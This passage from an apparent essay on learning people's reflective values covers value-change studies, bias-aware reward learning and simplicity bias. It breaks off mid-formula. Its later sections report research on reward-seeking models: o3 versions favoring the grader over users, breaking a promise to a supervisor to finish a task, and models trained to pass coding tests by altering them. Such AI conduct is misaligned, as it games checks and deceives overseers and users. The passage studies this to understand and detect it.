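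But people's individual trends over time explained only 1 to 2 percent of the variation. The rest of the variation within people followed no steady trend, and some of it was noise. Reflection could still explain some of it, since people may change their minds suddenly instead of gradually. The average changes were also small. The importance of universalism, which includes equality and a world at peace, rose by 0.021 standard deviations a year, or about a quarter of a standard deviation over the whole period. The importance of achievement and stimulation fell by 0.015 a year.

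The German results look more like growing wisdom. As people got older, they cared more about helping others and about conservation, and less about success. In the representative survey, however, conservation was measured by how important people considered a happy partnership and having children. Their answers changed most between their mid-twenties and mid-thirties, when many would have been starting families.

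Among the activists, openness to change lost importance in their thirties and regained it by their mid-forties. Smallenbroek and colleagues suggest that careers and young families may have left them little capacity for it. If so, a learner that treated their latest answers as their wisest would have concluded at 38 that they had outgrown openness to change, and would have had to reverse that conclusion at 46.

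Even a clear trend with age can be hard to interpret, because age, year of birth and survey year can't vary independently. Anyone who is 50 in 2019, for example, was born around 1969. A difference between 30-year-olds and 60-year-olds could come from aging or from growing up in different decades. Following the same people over time helps, but events that affect everybody can then look like aging. Smallenbroek and Stanciu left out data from the pandemic and adjusted for unemployment and economic growth, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

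### Life events and the passage of time

Pop and David (2026), in *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?*, combined 35 studies that measured values before and after events such as emigration, war, the birth of a child or a course of education. The average change was 0.33 standard deviations, which is usually considered small. This average obscures differences between the studies, which accounted for almost 98 percent of the variation in the results, with chance accounting for the rest.

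War and terrorist attacks had the largest effect, changing conservation values by 0.94 standard deviations, but that figure comes from only three samples. Education was associated with changes of 0.23 to 0.32 in the four groups of values. The passage of time, which the researchers counted as an event, was associated with changes of 0.28 to 0.46. If a study finds that students' values changed over three years at university, most of that change may therefore be due to the passage of time. To measure the effect of university, researchers would need to compare the students with similar people who didn't go.

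Pop and David looked for change in either direction. Their averages are positive for all four groups of values, even though under the theory opposing groups should move in opposite directions, so the averages are a better guide to the size of the change than to its direction. A war may well lead someone to think harder about what matters, but it can also make them afraid, and either would raise the importance they give to security.

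### Do inconsistent values change more?

One sign of reflection would be people revising values that conflict with each other. In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli give the example of Logan, who prefers Melville to Shakespeare and Shakespeare to Goethe. Noticing this might prompt him to prefer Melville to Goethe as well. In philosophers' accounts of reflective equilibrium, people revise their moral views in much the same way.

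Daniel, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *Value Incoherence Precedes Value Change*, tested the idea on 7,126 children and adolescents in 13 samples from six countries. Each reported their values two to six times, at intervals of three months to two years. The researchers chose young people because adults' values change slowly.

To measure incoherence, they drew a map with the ten values in a circle and placed each child at the point that best matched the child's ratings. A child who cares a lot about self-direction and little about conformity fits easily, because the map has points close to the first value and far from the second. A child who rates achievement very high and power very low fits poorly, because those two values are next to each other. The worse the fit, the more incoherent the child's values. The researchers used two versions of the map, one based on Schwartz's theory and one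 on the typical pattern in the child's own sample.

Children whose values were less coherent at the start changed more afterward. Of 88 correlations between initial incoherence and later change, 80 were positive and statistically significant. Averaged across samples, the correlations were 0.15 to 0.20 for the theoretical map and 0.29 to 0.40 for the map based on the child's own sample. Incoherence therefore accounted for 2 to 16 percent of the variation in how much children changed.

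Careless answers could produce the same result. A child who ticks boxes at random will look incoherent in the first survey and will appear to have changed by the second. The correlations were weaker when the researchers estimated change from a trend over three or more surveys than when they subtracted the first survey from the second. A trend averages out some of the carelessness, so the difference suggests that careless answers explain part of the correlations. This is weak evidence, because the two calculations used partly different samples.

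Even if the link is real, Daniel and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't reveal a mechanism. The children may have resolved conflicts between their values because those conflicts felt uncomfortable or made it hard to act. They may also have absorbed the values of people around them. The stronger results for the sample's own pattern would fit that explanation, since a child who departs from that pattern differs from other children of the same age and culture. A child with incoherent values may also have already been partway through a change. If self-direction has recently become more important to a girl and conformity hasn't yet become less so, her values will look incoherent until it does.

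The finding would be useful to a value learner even without an explanation. Where the woman's values conflict, the learner could lower its estimate of how likely they are to last, but it still couldn't predict which of them she would give up.

### People's forecasts of their own values

A designer could also ask the woman what she expects to value in ten years, but *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) gives a reason to distrust her answer. In the study, 2,717 adults rated ten values as they saw them now, and then either as they would have rated them ten years earlier or as they expected to rate them ten years later. People of any given age predicted less change over the next decade than people ten years older remembered from the last one. For example, 30-year-olds expected to change less by 40 than 40-year-olds said they had changed since 30.

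The comparison depends on memory, and the older group may have exaggerated how much they had changed. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the researchers should have measured how much people actually changed. They had partly done this for personality, by comparing their results with a separate survey that tested 3,808 adults twice, about ten years apart. The agreement between people's first and second tests was 0.52, where 1 would mean no change. In the researchers' own sample, the agreement was 0.51 between current and remembered personality and 0.65 between current and predicted personality. So people remembered about the right amount of change but predicted too little. The researchers did not make this check for values.

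Berreby also reports a statistical objection from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg. In another part of the research, people predicted whether they would still have the same best friend and the same favorite food, music, hobby and type of vacation. Suppose each of the five has an independent 30 percent chance of changing. The best guess for each one is that it will stay the same, yet the chance that at least one changes is $1 - 0.7^5$, or 83 percent. Someone who answers "the same" five times may therefore still expect some change. Ratings of values have a similar problem, because a person who thinks a rating could rise or fall may sensibly predict that it will stay the same. Quoidbach and colleagues avoided this in a study of 1,163 people by asking how much they would "change as a person", and the difference remained, although that question wasn't specifically about values.

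*A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) measured actual change in values among 155 college students over a year and 203 graduating seniors over four months. On average across values, personality and a knowledge quiz, participants changed more than they had predicted and more than they later remembered. They especially underestimated decline. About half got worse on most measures, but few had expected to.

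Noise probably inflates this gap. A student predicts her future ratings minutes after giving her current ones, so her mood affects both. Her actual ratings a year later reflect the mood of a different day, and the difference counts as change. The one measure on which people didn't underestimate how much they would change was a ten-question personality test. It was also more reliable than the shorter personality test, with a correlation of 0.92 between answers two weeks apart, compared with 0.80.

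The researchers' definition of improvement is also odd when applied to values. They counted an increase in the importance of nearly any value, including power, as an improvement, because a separate group of people had said they would be pleased by such increases. By this definition, a student who came to care less about power would have counted as declining.

Findings about life satisfaction depend heavily on what researchers count as change. Harris and Busseri reported in 2019 that most Americans in a long-running survey either predicted their future satisfaction accurately or expected too much change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson reanalyzed the same survey in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* (2020) and concluded that people expected too little change. Average satisfaction had stayed almost constant, but individuals' satisfaction had risen or fallen by more than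 they predicted. Harris and Busseri stood by their conclusion in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'* (2020). The end of history illusion may not be universal. *The Psychologist* describes research by Brian Haas and Kazufumi Omura that found differences between Japanese and American participants.

This evidence suggests that the woman's forecast of her future values will be too close to her present ones. A learner that relied on her answer about what she would want after years of thought might therefore learn her present preferences instead of her reflective ones.

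### Making people reflect

None of these surveys controlled who reflected. To find out what reflection does, researchers have to prompt some people to think about their values, then compare those people with similar people who weren't prompted.

Pop and David's review includes a few interventions designed to change values. Their average effects were about half a standard deviation, larger than the effect of education or time on the same values, but these figures come from only three to six samples. Daniel and colleagues point out that some interventions lead people to re-evaluate their values, while others only bring certain values to mind, and that the changes may not last. For example, reminding the woman of her sister just before she fills in a questionnaire could raise her rating of family without any reflection.

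Teaching experiments can also measure behavior. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradley Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) assigned 1,143 university students to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. The students read an article, could watch a video and spent 50 minutes discussing the topic. Afterward, 43 percent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, compared with 29 percent of the charity group. The researchers also obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 students. The share of larger purchases that included meat fell from 52 to 45 percent in the meat group and stayed at 52 percent in the charity group.

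Aging and noise should affect both groups equally, so they can't explain the difference, but social pressure still could. The students may have found the arguments convincing, but they may also have been upset by the video or picked up what their instructors thought, and the researchers couldn't tell which part of the teaching had worked. A useful follow-up would teach a third group the best arguments for eating meat. If those students moved just as far in the other direction, the experiment would be measuring persuasion more than reflection.

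Deliberative polls try to avoid this by presenting both sides. The organizers invite a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials and let them discuss the issues and question experts. In 2019, more than 500 American voters spent a weekend doing this in America in One Room. James Fishkin and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, report that about a year later the participants still differed from a control group in how they intended to vote and how they voted. The researchers argue that this was because deliberating had made them more engaged in politics. The lasting effect may therefore have been a habit of paying attention, which could keep changing people's views long after the weekend.

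Reflection should also remove errors, at least the well-known ones. People judge a public health program differently when it is described by the lives it will save rather than the deaths it won't prevent, even if the numbers are the same. Their verdicts on moral dilemmas also depend on which dilemma they read first. Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested professional philosophers and other academics for both biases. They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider variations of the case and other ways of describing it. This didn't reduce either bias, and the philosophers were as biased as everyone else. Short reflection therefore isn't enough to make present judgments reliable. Longer reflection might do better, but the philosophers who said they were experts on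 these issues had presumably done plenty of it, and they were still biased.

### Who should get the kidney?

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to make the same moral judgments repeatedly. Participants chose which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. The descriptions listed eight facts about each patient, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, past violent crimes and the years of life the transplant would add.

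Participants did up to five sessions over as long as two weeks. Each session contained 60 pairs and took about 22 minutes. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the order of the facts and swapped the patients' positions so that people wouldn't recognize the repeats. The results cover only the 404 of 1,410 participants who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

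When people saw the same pair of patients repeatedly, they departed from their own usual answer between 6 and 20 percent of the time on average. Someone who decided by tossing a coin would do so a little over a third of the time. Reversals were rare when nearly all the facts favored one patient and more common when the facts were evenly split. People who considered more facts or took longer to answer were less consistent.

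The researchers then fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session, which estimated how much weight the person gave to each fact. To find out whether someone's way of deciding had changed, they had the models from two sessions judge 10,000 random pairs, and calculated

$$\frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $p_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the two models agreed and $p_{\text{exp}}$ is how often they would have agreed by chance. If they agreed on 80 percent of pairs and chance would give 50 percent, the score is 0.6. Scores were lower for sessions further apart, but the correlation with time was only −0.12. Some disagreement is inevitable, because 60 choices don't determine eight weights very precisely.

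Keswani and colleagues also measured how complicated each model was, using the entropy of its weights,

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{8} w_k \ln w_k$$

where $w_k$ is the share of the total weight that goes to fact $k$. A person who considers only one fact scores 0. One who gives two facts equal weight scores 0.69, and one who gives all eight equal weight scores 2.08.

The researchers divided the participants into four groups, according to whether their answers and their models were more or less stable than the median.

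| Answers | Models | People | What happened to their models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Started simple and became simpler |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started more complicated and became simpler |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Stayed complicated, with similar weights |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Stayed complicated, with changing weights |

The 196 people with stable answers tended to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on. For example, a participant who began by weighing all eight facts might have ended up looking mainly at the years of life gained and the years spent waiting.

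This change could reflect insight, since after a few hundred cases she may have concluded that a patient's drinking or ability to work shouldn't affect who gets a kidney. Other research suggests that people often form their preferences while choosing, starting with complicated rules and simplifying them. The change could equally reflect fatigue. By the fifth session, she was reading her three-hundredth pair of patients for 12 dollars an hour, and reading two numbers takes less effort than reading eight. A machine should follow her later choices if she had learned something, but her earlier, more careful ones if she was tired.

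We can't tell the two apart from her choices, because a person who thinks drinking is irrelevant and a person who has stopped reading the line about it choose the same patient. More sessions of the same kind wouldn't help. Keswani and colleagues conclude that learning from choices alone is fundamentally limited here and that researchers need to ask people for their reasons.

If tiredness within a session made her rule simpler, the rule should become complicated again at the start of the next session. Boredom with the whole study might last longer, so the researchers could test for it by offering her a long break or telling her that a hospital would use her next ten answers. They could also show her a pair for which her early and late rules gave different answers, point out the facts she had stopped using, and ask which choice she stood by. If she still stood by the simpler rule's choice,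 fatigue would be a poor explanation.

The instability also made people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained neural networks on each participant's choices. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the group that was unstable in both respects than for the group that was stable in both. For the unstable group, predictions usually got worse as the training data got older. The researchers ask whether a machine should follow such a person's earlier preferences, the later ones, some combination or neither.

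Suppose a learner has a simplicity prior and each weight takes 10 bits to record. A rule that uses all eight facts takes 80 bits, and a rule that uses two takes about 25, including 5 bits to specify which two. The prior favors the shorter rule by 55 bits. Unless her choices provide enough evidence to outweigh that difference, the learner will adopt the shorter rule whether she thought carefully about the patients or stopped reading about them.

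## Experiments on what trained reward learners pick up

Nobody knew the kidney participants' real values, so nobody could check whether a learner had found them. In a simulation, a researcher decides what an invented person values and how their planning goes wrong, and can then compare those values with what a learner infers from the person's behavior.

### Temptation and false beliefs

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents a learner that allows for temptation and mistaken beliefs. In the paper's examples, imaginary people walk around a small map with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. Alice takes the shortest route toward the cafe but goes into a donut store she passes on the way. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the donut store.

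Alice's walk is hard to explain if she plans well. If she wanted donuts, the other branch was closer, and if she wanted the cafe, she should have kept walking. The learner's hypotheses therefore also include people who discount the future hyperbolically, like the person with the gym membership. A naive person of this kind doesn't foresee that the donuts will look better up close, while a sophisticated one does and plans around it, as Beth does with her detour and the phone owner does with the lockbox.

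The learner infers from Alice's walk that she either chooses very randomly or is naive. If she is naive, the cafe must be worth more to her than the donuts, but not so much more that she would have resisted them. This narrow range counts against the temptation account, even though the learner has no explicit simplicity prior. Suppose, for illustration, that the cafe's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and that only values between 6 and 7 would make Alice set out for the cafe and then give in. The temptation account then gives her walk a tenth of the probability it would have if every value worked, a penalty of $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits. A learner can thus penalize an account for needing finely tuned values even if it starts out treating all accounts equally.

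More observations can make up for this. In one test, a person went to the donut store twice and the cafe once. A learner that ignored temptation inferred that the person preferred donuts and treated the cafe visit as noise. The learner of Evans and colleagues put the probability that the person preferred the cafe at 59 percent, and 54 percent of 50 human judges also chose the cafe. The margin was 7 points either way, so the judges may have been evenly split. Still, the judges didn't simply assume that the person preferred the place visited most often.

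People's explanations also depended on what else they knew. Judges who had already seen the walker go to the cafe twice rated temptation the best explanation of Alice's walk. Other judges, who hadn't seen this and didn't know what the walker believed, more often suggested that the walker didn't know about the closer donut store or preferred the farther one.

So a learner can infer that the woman with the phone prefers to lock it away, even though she scrolls on five evenings in seven, because its designers treated the pull of nearby rewards as a bias rather than as part of what she wants. The human judges share this normative assumption, at least about donuts, but their agreement doesn't show what Alice would say after thinking about it.

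### Learning the biases from data

A learner that assumes the wrong bias can infer the wrong preferences. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and finishes late. The student underestimated the work, but a learner that knew only about hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

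The researchers therefore tried to train a neural network to learn the planner, including its biases. They simulated 12 kinds of people moving around a grid in which seven squares had positive or negative rewards. Some were rational, and others were shortsighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation. Half of the 12 also chose their actions with some randomness. The researchers gave the network 8,000 demonstrations, then measured how much of the available reward a machine would collect if it planned perfectly with the reward function the network had inferred.

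| Learner's approach to the planner | Average share of possible reward | Moves predicted correctly for a rational person |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes people are perfectly rational | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assumes people are rational with random noise | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learns the planner from 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Starts with a rational planner and adjusts it | 86.4% | 63.6% |
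| Learns the planner with no such start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The learner in the last row, which had the most freedom, was the best at predicting people's moves in new mazes, but what it had learned about their values was almost worthless. This is roughly what we would expect from the impossibility theorem, since a flexible planner can fit behavior whatever reward function it is paired with. Tests that judge a value learner by its predictions can therefore be misleading.

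Learning the planner worked well once the researchers assumed either that people are close to rational or that some of their goals are known. Starting from a near-rational planner acts like a prior, favoring some accounts of behavior over others, but the researchers chose that starting point because it seemed right about people. They also used a standard technique to keep the network's weights small, which favors simpler planners, but this didn't lead the learner to the right values without the near-rational start.

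Neural networks also plan imprecisely. When Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact rational planner, the learner recovered 98 percent of the reward for a rational person, compared with about 87 percent when it learned the planner. They concluded that this loss of precision outweighed the benefit of learning biases. But precision helps only if the assumption about the person is roughly right. The exact planner recovered less than 9 percent of the reward for a person who was rational apart from random noise, and 72 percent on average across all the simulated people.

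A bias can make someone's values easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person choosing between two rewards that lie past a hole. A rational person would avoid the hole whichever reward was larger, so a learner couldn't infer which one they preferred. An optimist would risk the hole to reach the larger reward. The learner can use this only if it models the person as an optimist. Otherwise it might infer that the person doesn't mind falling into holes.

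Later work has mostly relied on more information about the person instead of a better general rule. The supervised method of Schwarzer and colleagues needs examples with known rewards, and the method of Kim and colleagues needs a limit on how badly each demonstrator behaves. None of these simulations includes a person whose reflective preferences differ from their present ones because they have thought about their life. Each simulated person has one fixed reward function, and the only question is how well the person pursues it.

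### Networks and simple functions

Chris Mingard and colleagues, in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied networks that turn seven yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no answer. The 128 possible inputs allow $2^{128}$, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, possible functions, nearly all of which look random. Yet networks with random weights produce simple functions far more often than complicated ones. This bias is strong enough to offset the much larger number of complicated functions. When the researchers weakened it by changing the scale of the starting weights, the networks did worse at learning simple functions from examples.

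This is good evidence that networks have a simplicity bias, but the bias is toward simple functions from inputs to outputs, not simple accounts of someone's values. A network might learn that the woman scrolls unless she has a meeting the next morning. That prediction doesn't depend on whether the scrolling is a pleasure, a mistake or both, but applying a simplicity prior over values would require choosing among those readings.

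The difference starts to matter when a network acts on what it has learned. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a famous example in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and the agent learned to run right instead of going to the coin. Both goals had predicted the reward equally well during training, and moving the coin revealed which one the agent had learned.

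This comes close to the test that the simplicity argument needs, in which a learner picks the cruder of two targets that fit the data equally well. Running right is plausibly the simpler target, because the agent doesn't have to recognize a coin. But it also had a head start, since the agent had to run right before it could reach any coins. Another example, a program meant to detect pneumonia that instead learned to recognize which hospital had taken an X-ray, is weaker evidence. If patients at one hospital are sicker, knowing the hospital improves the predictions, and the program may have used it for that reason.

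*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes an agent that learned the harder target in stages when the data favored it. The agent was trained to find cheese, which was in the top-left corner in about a third of the training episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. At first the agent moved up and left with equal probability. Then it headed reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could. It went straight to the cheese only in the third phase. Its performance and a measure of its complexity rose in steps at the same time.

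In the phone example, the learner likewise began with a crude account and switched abruptly to more detailed ones once those saved enough bits. The cheese agent would have ended up with a crude target if training had stopped early. With enough training, it learned the right one, because heading for the corner kept missing the cheese. The coin agent's training never penalized running right, so longer training of the same kind would have put no pressure on it to change.

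### What a comparison is evidence of

Developers often train a reward model, a network that scores a system's behavior, on people's choices between two examples of behavior. What the model learns depends on what the developer assumes people are comparing. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, found that nearly all recent work assumed people prefer whichever example has more total reward.

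The counterexample is a pair of short clips of a car. In the first, the car speeds toward a brick wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, the car heads toward a wall but escapes with a scrape. Only the second clip shows any damage, so under the usual assumption people would prefer the first, but most would presumably prefer the second.

Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge how far each clip falls short of the best possible driving. When actions have predictable results, this shortfall, or regret, is

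$$\text{regret} = V(\text{start}) - \big(\text{reward in the clip} + V(\text{end})\big)$$

where $V$ is the best total reward still achievable from a given situation. Suppose a crash costs 100 and a scrape costs 1. The first clip starts from safety, where $V = 0$, and ends with an unavoidable crash, where $V = -100$. Its regret is $0 - (0 - 100) = 100$. In the second clip, the best achievable total at the start is −1, the scrape costs 1 and the car ends up safe, so the regret is $-1 - (-1 + 0) = 0$.

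If people compare behaviors by regret but the learner's model assumes they compare total reward, it may infer that people like scraping walls. This mistake can happen without a simplicity bias. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret determine a reward function under which the right behavior is optimal, while comparisons based on total reward sometimes don't. In a grid world, the regret model also predicted people's comparisons more accurately and led to behavior that better matched their preferences.

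Now suppose the woman compares half an hour of scrolling with half an hour of getting ready for bed. She may choose scrolling if she judges only what happens during each half hour, but bed if she considers the situation each one leaves her in. A learner can't tell from a single choice which way she is judging. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, and that training them or changing how the question appears on the screen can influence which way they do. Asking her to consider the morning could therefore bring her ratings closer to her reflective preferences without any change to the learner. But the regret model assumes that she can recognize a good evening, and she may not be able to if she doesn't know how much sleep she loses to the feed.

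### Length, confidence and flattery

People often worry that chatbots' reward models learn to favor answers that are long, sound confident or agree with the user. Simplicity bias could explain the preference for long answers, since length is easier for a network to detect than accuracy. But people may prefer longer answers themselves, in which case the reward model has learned their present preferences correctly.

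To tell these explanations apart, a researcher could collect pairs in which the longer answer is less accurate, and leave them out of training. If people choose the longer answer in 30 percent of these pairs and the reward model chooses it in 70 percent, the learning process has added 40 percentage points to the bias. If people also choose it in 70 percent, the learning process has added nothing. The same test works for flattery, using pairs in which the more accurate answer contradicts the user.

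Even a gap of 40 points wouldn't show that simplicity was the cause. If longer answers were also more accurate in the training data, the reward model might have relied on length because it was more common or less noisy than the available signs of accuracy. To test whether simplicity was the cause, a researcher would have to make length and accuracy equally good predictors of the ratings, and then make accuracy easier to detect, for instance by attaching a fact-checker's verdict to each answer. If the model then stopped relying on length, the ease of detecting length would be a convincing explanation for its earlier reliance.

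Features can also spread later, when developers use a reward to train the chatbot itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this in a simple simulation. The policy is a table that stores each action's probability separately, and the reward depends only on the action's quality. A trait that often accompanied quality became more common even though it had no effect on the reward.

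The arithmetic is easy to follow with answers to questions. Suppose a chatbot produces 50 good answers and 50 bad ones, and that 35 of the good answers and 15 of the bad ones are long. Half of all its answers are long. If training doubles the weight of the good answers, long answers make up

$$\frac{2 \times 35 + 15}{2 \times 50 + 50} = 57\%$$

of the total. Another doubling raises this to 62 percent, and it approaches 70 percent as the bad answers disappear. Nobody has rewarded length. And a table that stores every answer separately has no reason to prefer simple functions, so simplicity can't explain the increase.

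In the simulation, a trait that never appeared at the start couldn't spread, however strongly it would have gone along with reward. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the training of a language model. In the training method it describes, the model produces several answers to the same prompt, and answers that score above the group's average become more likely. A behavior's weight, on a logarithmic scale, changes with each batch by

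$$\Delta\theta = c\,\pi\,\bar{A}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of answers that show the behavior, $\bar{A}$ is how far they score above average, and $c$ is a constant that depends on the training setup. A behavior that appears in 40 percent of answers with an advantage of 0.1 gains $0.04c$. One that appears in 1 percent of answers with an advantage of 1 gains only $0.01c$, even though its advantage is ten times as large.

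Using data from 318 training runs, the Beam researchers found that starting frequency and advantage together predicted how behaviors changed better than starting frequency alone. Their formula doesn't include simplicity, though simplicity could still matter indirectly by making some behaviors common before this stage of training. Even so, a researcher who finds a crude behavior in a finished chatbot should first ask how common it was at the start and how much reward it earned.

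### Pleasing the grader

Højmark and colleagues studied reward-seeking, a proxy that every system trained on rewards could learn. A reward-seeking model does whatever it predicts will be rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores its answers in training. As long as the grader rewards what users want, this model behaves identically to one that has learned to do what users want.

In one obvious case of favoring the grader over the user, a version of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training saw a request for an odd number alongside a note indicating that a grader would reward even ones. It decided to ignore the user. But telling a model what its grader rewards isn't a reliable test, because the model may realize it is being tested. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

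The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs through training. They generated thousands of fake memos, articles and style guides claiming, for example, that the grader rewarded single quotation marks in computer code while users preferred double ones. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences reversed. Both styles work equally well, so a difference between the copies should show whose preferences the model follows. The documents had to describe conflicting preferences because in early experiments, when they described only one party's preferences, models often assumed that everyone else shared them.

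To check the method, the researchers built three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in most cases. The main exception was the model built to please users, which still leaned slightly toward the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The original model had already leaned toward the grader.

When the method was applied to four versions of o3 from different stages of one training run, later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership and a fictional European law. Their choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The trend toward the grader was clear on some coding tasks and weak or uncertain on others.

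A second experiment tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use an editing tool that would let it finish its task. The late version of o3 broke its promise 87 percent of the time when its documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and leadership wanted honesty, and 9 percent of the time when they said the reverse. For the early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent.

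Højmark and colleagues usually compare such rates on a log-odds scale, because a rate near 0 or 100 percent has little room to move. On this scale the late version's gap is

$$\ln\frac{0.87}{0.13} - \ln\frac{0.09}{0.91} \approx 4.2$$

and the early version's is about 0.7. The difference in percentage points, 78 against 16, leads to the same conclusion. A task that tempted the models to falsify reports gave a similar result.

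This evidence comes from a single training run and may not generalize. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. The reason may be that Olmo did not become a reward-seeker. But Højmark and colleagues warn that a null result on a new model could also mean that the documents didn't work, and they needed many attempts to make their documents influence behavior reliably.

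### Is grader-pleasing the simple option?

Pleasing the grader isn't obviously a simple goal, since the model has to work out that a grader exists and what it checks, but it has the advantage of working in many settings. *Physics of RL*, a post that explores this with a toy mathematical model, proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for testing such arguments by measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

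A rough calculation shows why variety in training environments might matter. Suppose a model has 1,000 training episodes. If all are in one environment, a trick that works only there has 1,000 chances to improve. If they are spread evenly over 100 environments, each local trick has ten chances, while a general strategy still has 1,000. In the toy model, reward-seeking could win even if it was very rare at the start, provided training was varied enough.

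This resembles the earlier point that using an idealization procedure for many people could make up for its length. One general rule can replace many special ones, so varied training does, in a sense, favor short descriptions. But a rule can be general without being about pleasing the grader. A commenter on *Physics of RL* points out that arithmetic also works across environments and isn't reward-seeking. "Find out what the user wants and do it" is just as general as "find out what the grader rewards and do it", and about as long.

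The grader's mistakes explain why a model would favor the grader over the user better than a simplicity bias does. Suppose the grader and the user agree on 980 of 1,000 tasks. A model that follows the grader can earn the reward on all 1,000, while one that follows the user misses it on 20. Training then favors following the grader because it scores higher, even without a simplicity bias.

Evidence from models that had learned to cheat fits this explanation. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained two models on coding tasks that they could pass by altering the tests. The trained version of gpt-oss-120b shifted toward the grader's preferred coding style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The trained version of Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. The fake documents never mentioned altering tests, so the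 models seem to have learned something broader than how to alter them.

To find out whether simplicity also plays a part, researchers could train a model in many environments where the grader never makes a mistake. If the model still came to prefer the grader, the reward couldn't explain why, so they could look at simplicity and at how common each strategy was initially. More data from these environments wouldn't break the tie in reward, because a model that predicted the grader correctly would still earn full reward.

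### Learning from people's later judgments

In most of these experiments, the grader scores an answer as soon as the model finishes it. A chatbot that helps the woman choose a video gets a good rating from her at ten in the evening, but might get a worse one at seven the next morning. A designer could wait for the later rating, or show her how much she slept before asking her to rate the chatbot. Waiting gives her time away from the feed, while the sleep record gives her information, so an experiment would have to vary them separately to show which one mattered.

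Such an experiment would also have to allow for noise. Suppose people reverse 15 percent of their choices when they see the same pair again within an hour, which is in line with how often the kidney participants reversed themselves, and 25 percent when they see it a week later. Only about 10 of those 25 percentage points could then come from the week's delay. Similarly, if a researcher trained one reward model on early ratings and another on late ones, the two would disagree on some answers even if the delay had changed nothing. To show an effect of delay, they would have to disagree more than two models trained on separate batches of early ratings.

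The later ratings might still not be reflective. By morning the woman may be judging the evening by her headache, or she may have forgotten how much she needed a rest. Asking her to compare the two ratings and say which one she stands by and why would give the learner a third judgment and some evidence about why the first two differed.

A language model could instead predict the later judgment, so that nobody has to wait for it. High accuracy alone wouldn't prove much. For example, the ethics class on eating meat raised agreement that factory-farmed meat is unethical by 14 percentage points. If nobody moved in the other direction, a model that predicted no change for anyone would be correct for 86 percent of people. A useful test would therefore include only people who changed their minds and similar people who didn't, and check whether the model could tell them apart using information from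 before the class began.

Researchers could adapt the method of Højmark and colleagues to test what a chatbot does with such predictions. They could train one copy of a model on documents claiming that users enjoy long answers at the time but later wish they had read short ones, and another copy on documents claiming the reverse. If both copies wrote answers of the length their documents said users enjoy at the time, the model would be following present preferences even though it had information about reflective ones. The documents would have to avoid mentioning the grader, or a reward-seeking model might choose whichever length it thought would score better.

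## Deployed recommenders and chatbots that learn from user behavior

Recommenders and chatbots learn from hundreds of millions of people, mostly from what those people do or say in the moment. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that even a company that cared only about its users, and not about profiting from their attention, could give them things they later regret. They compare such a company to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and kindly refills it, while the guest is hoping that someone will take the bowl away.

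### More engagement, less benefit

Kleinberg and colleagues model a user as two selves, one impulsive and one reflective. Suppose the woman with the phone is watching short videos. After each video, her impulsive self wants another with probability $p$, in which case she watches it without deciding to. Otherwise her reflective self chooses whether to stop. That self gets an average value $v$ from each video while it is still interested, and after each video it stays interested with probability $q$. For every video she watches, she also gives up $W$, the value of whatever else she could be doing.

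On average she watches $1/(1-q)$ videos that her reflective self gets something from, and then $p/(1-p)$ more that only her impulsive self wants. Her expected benefit from a session is therefore

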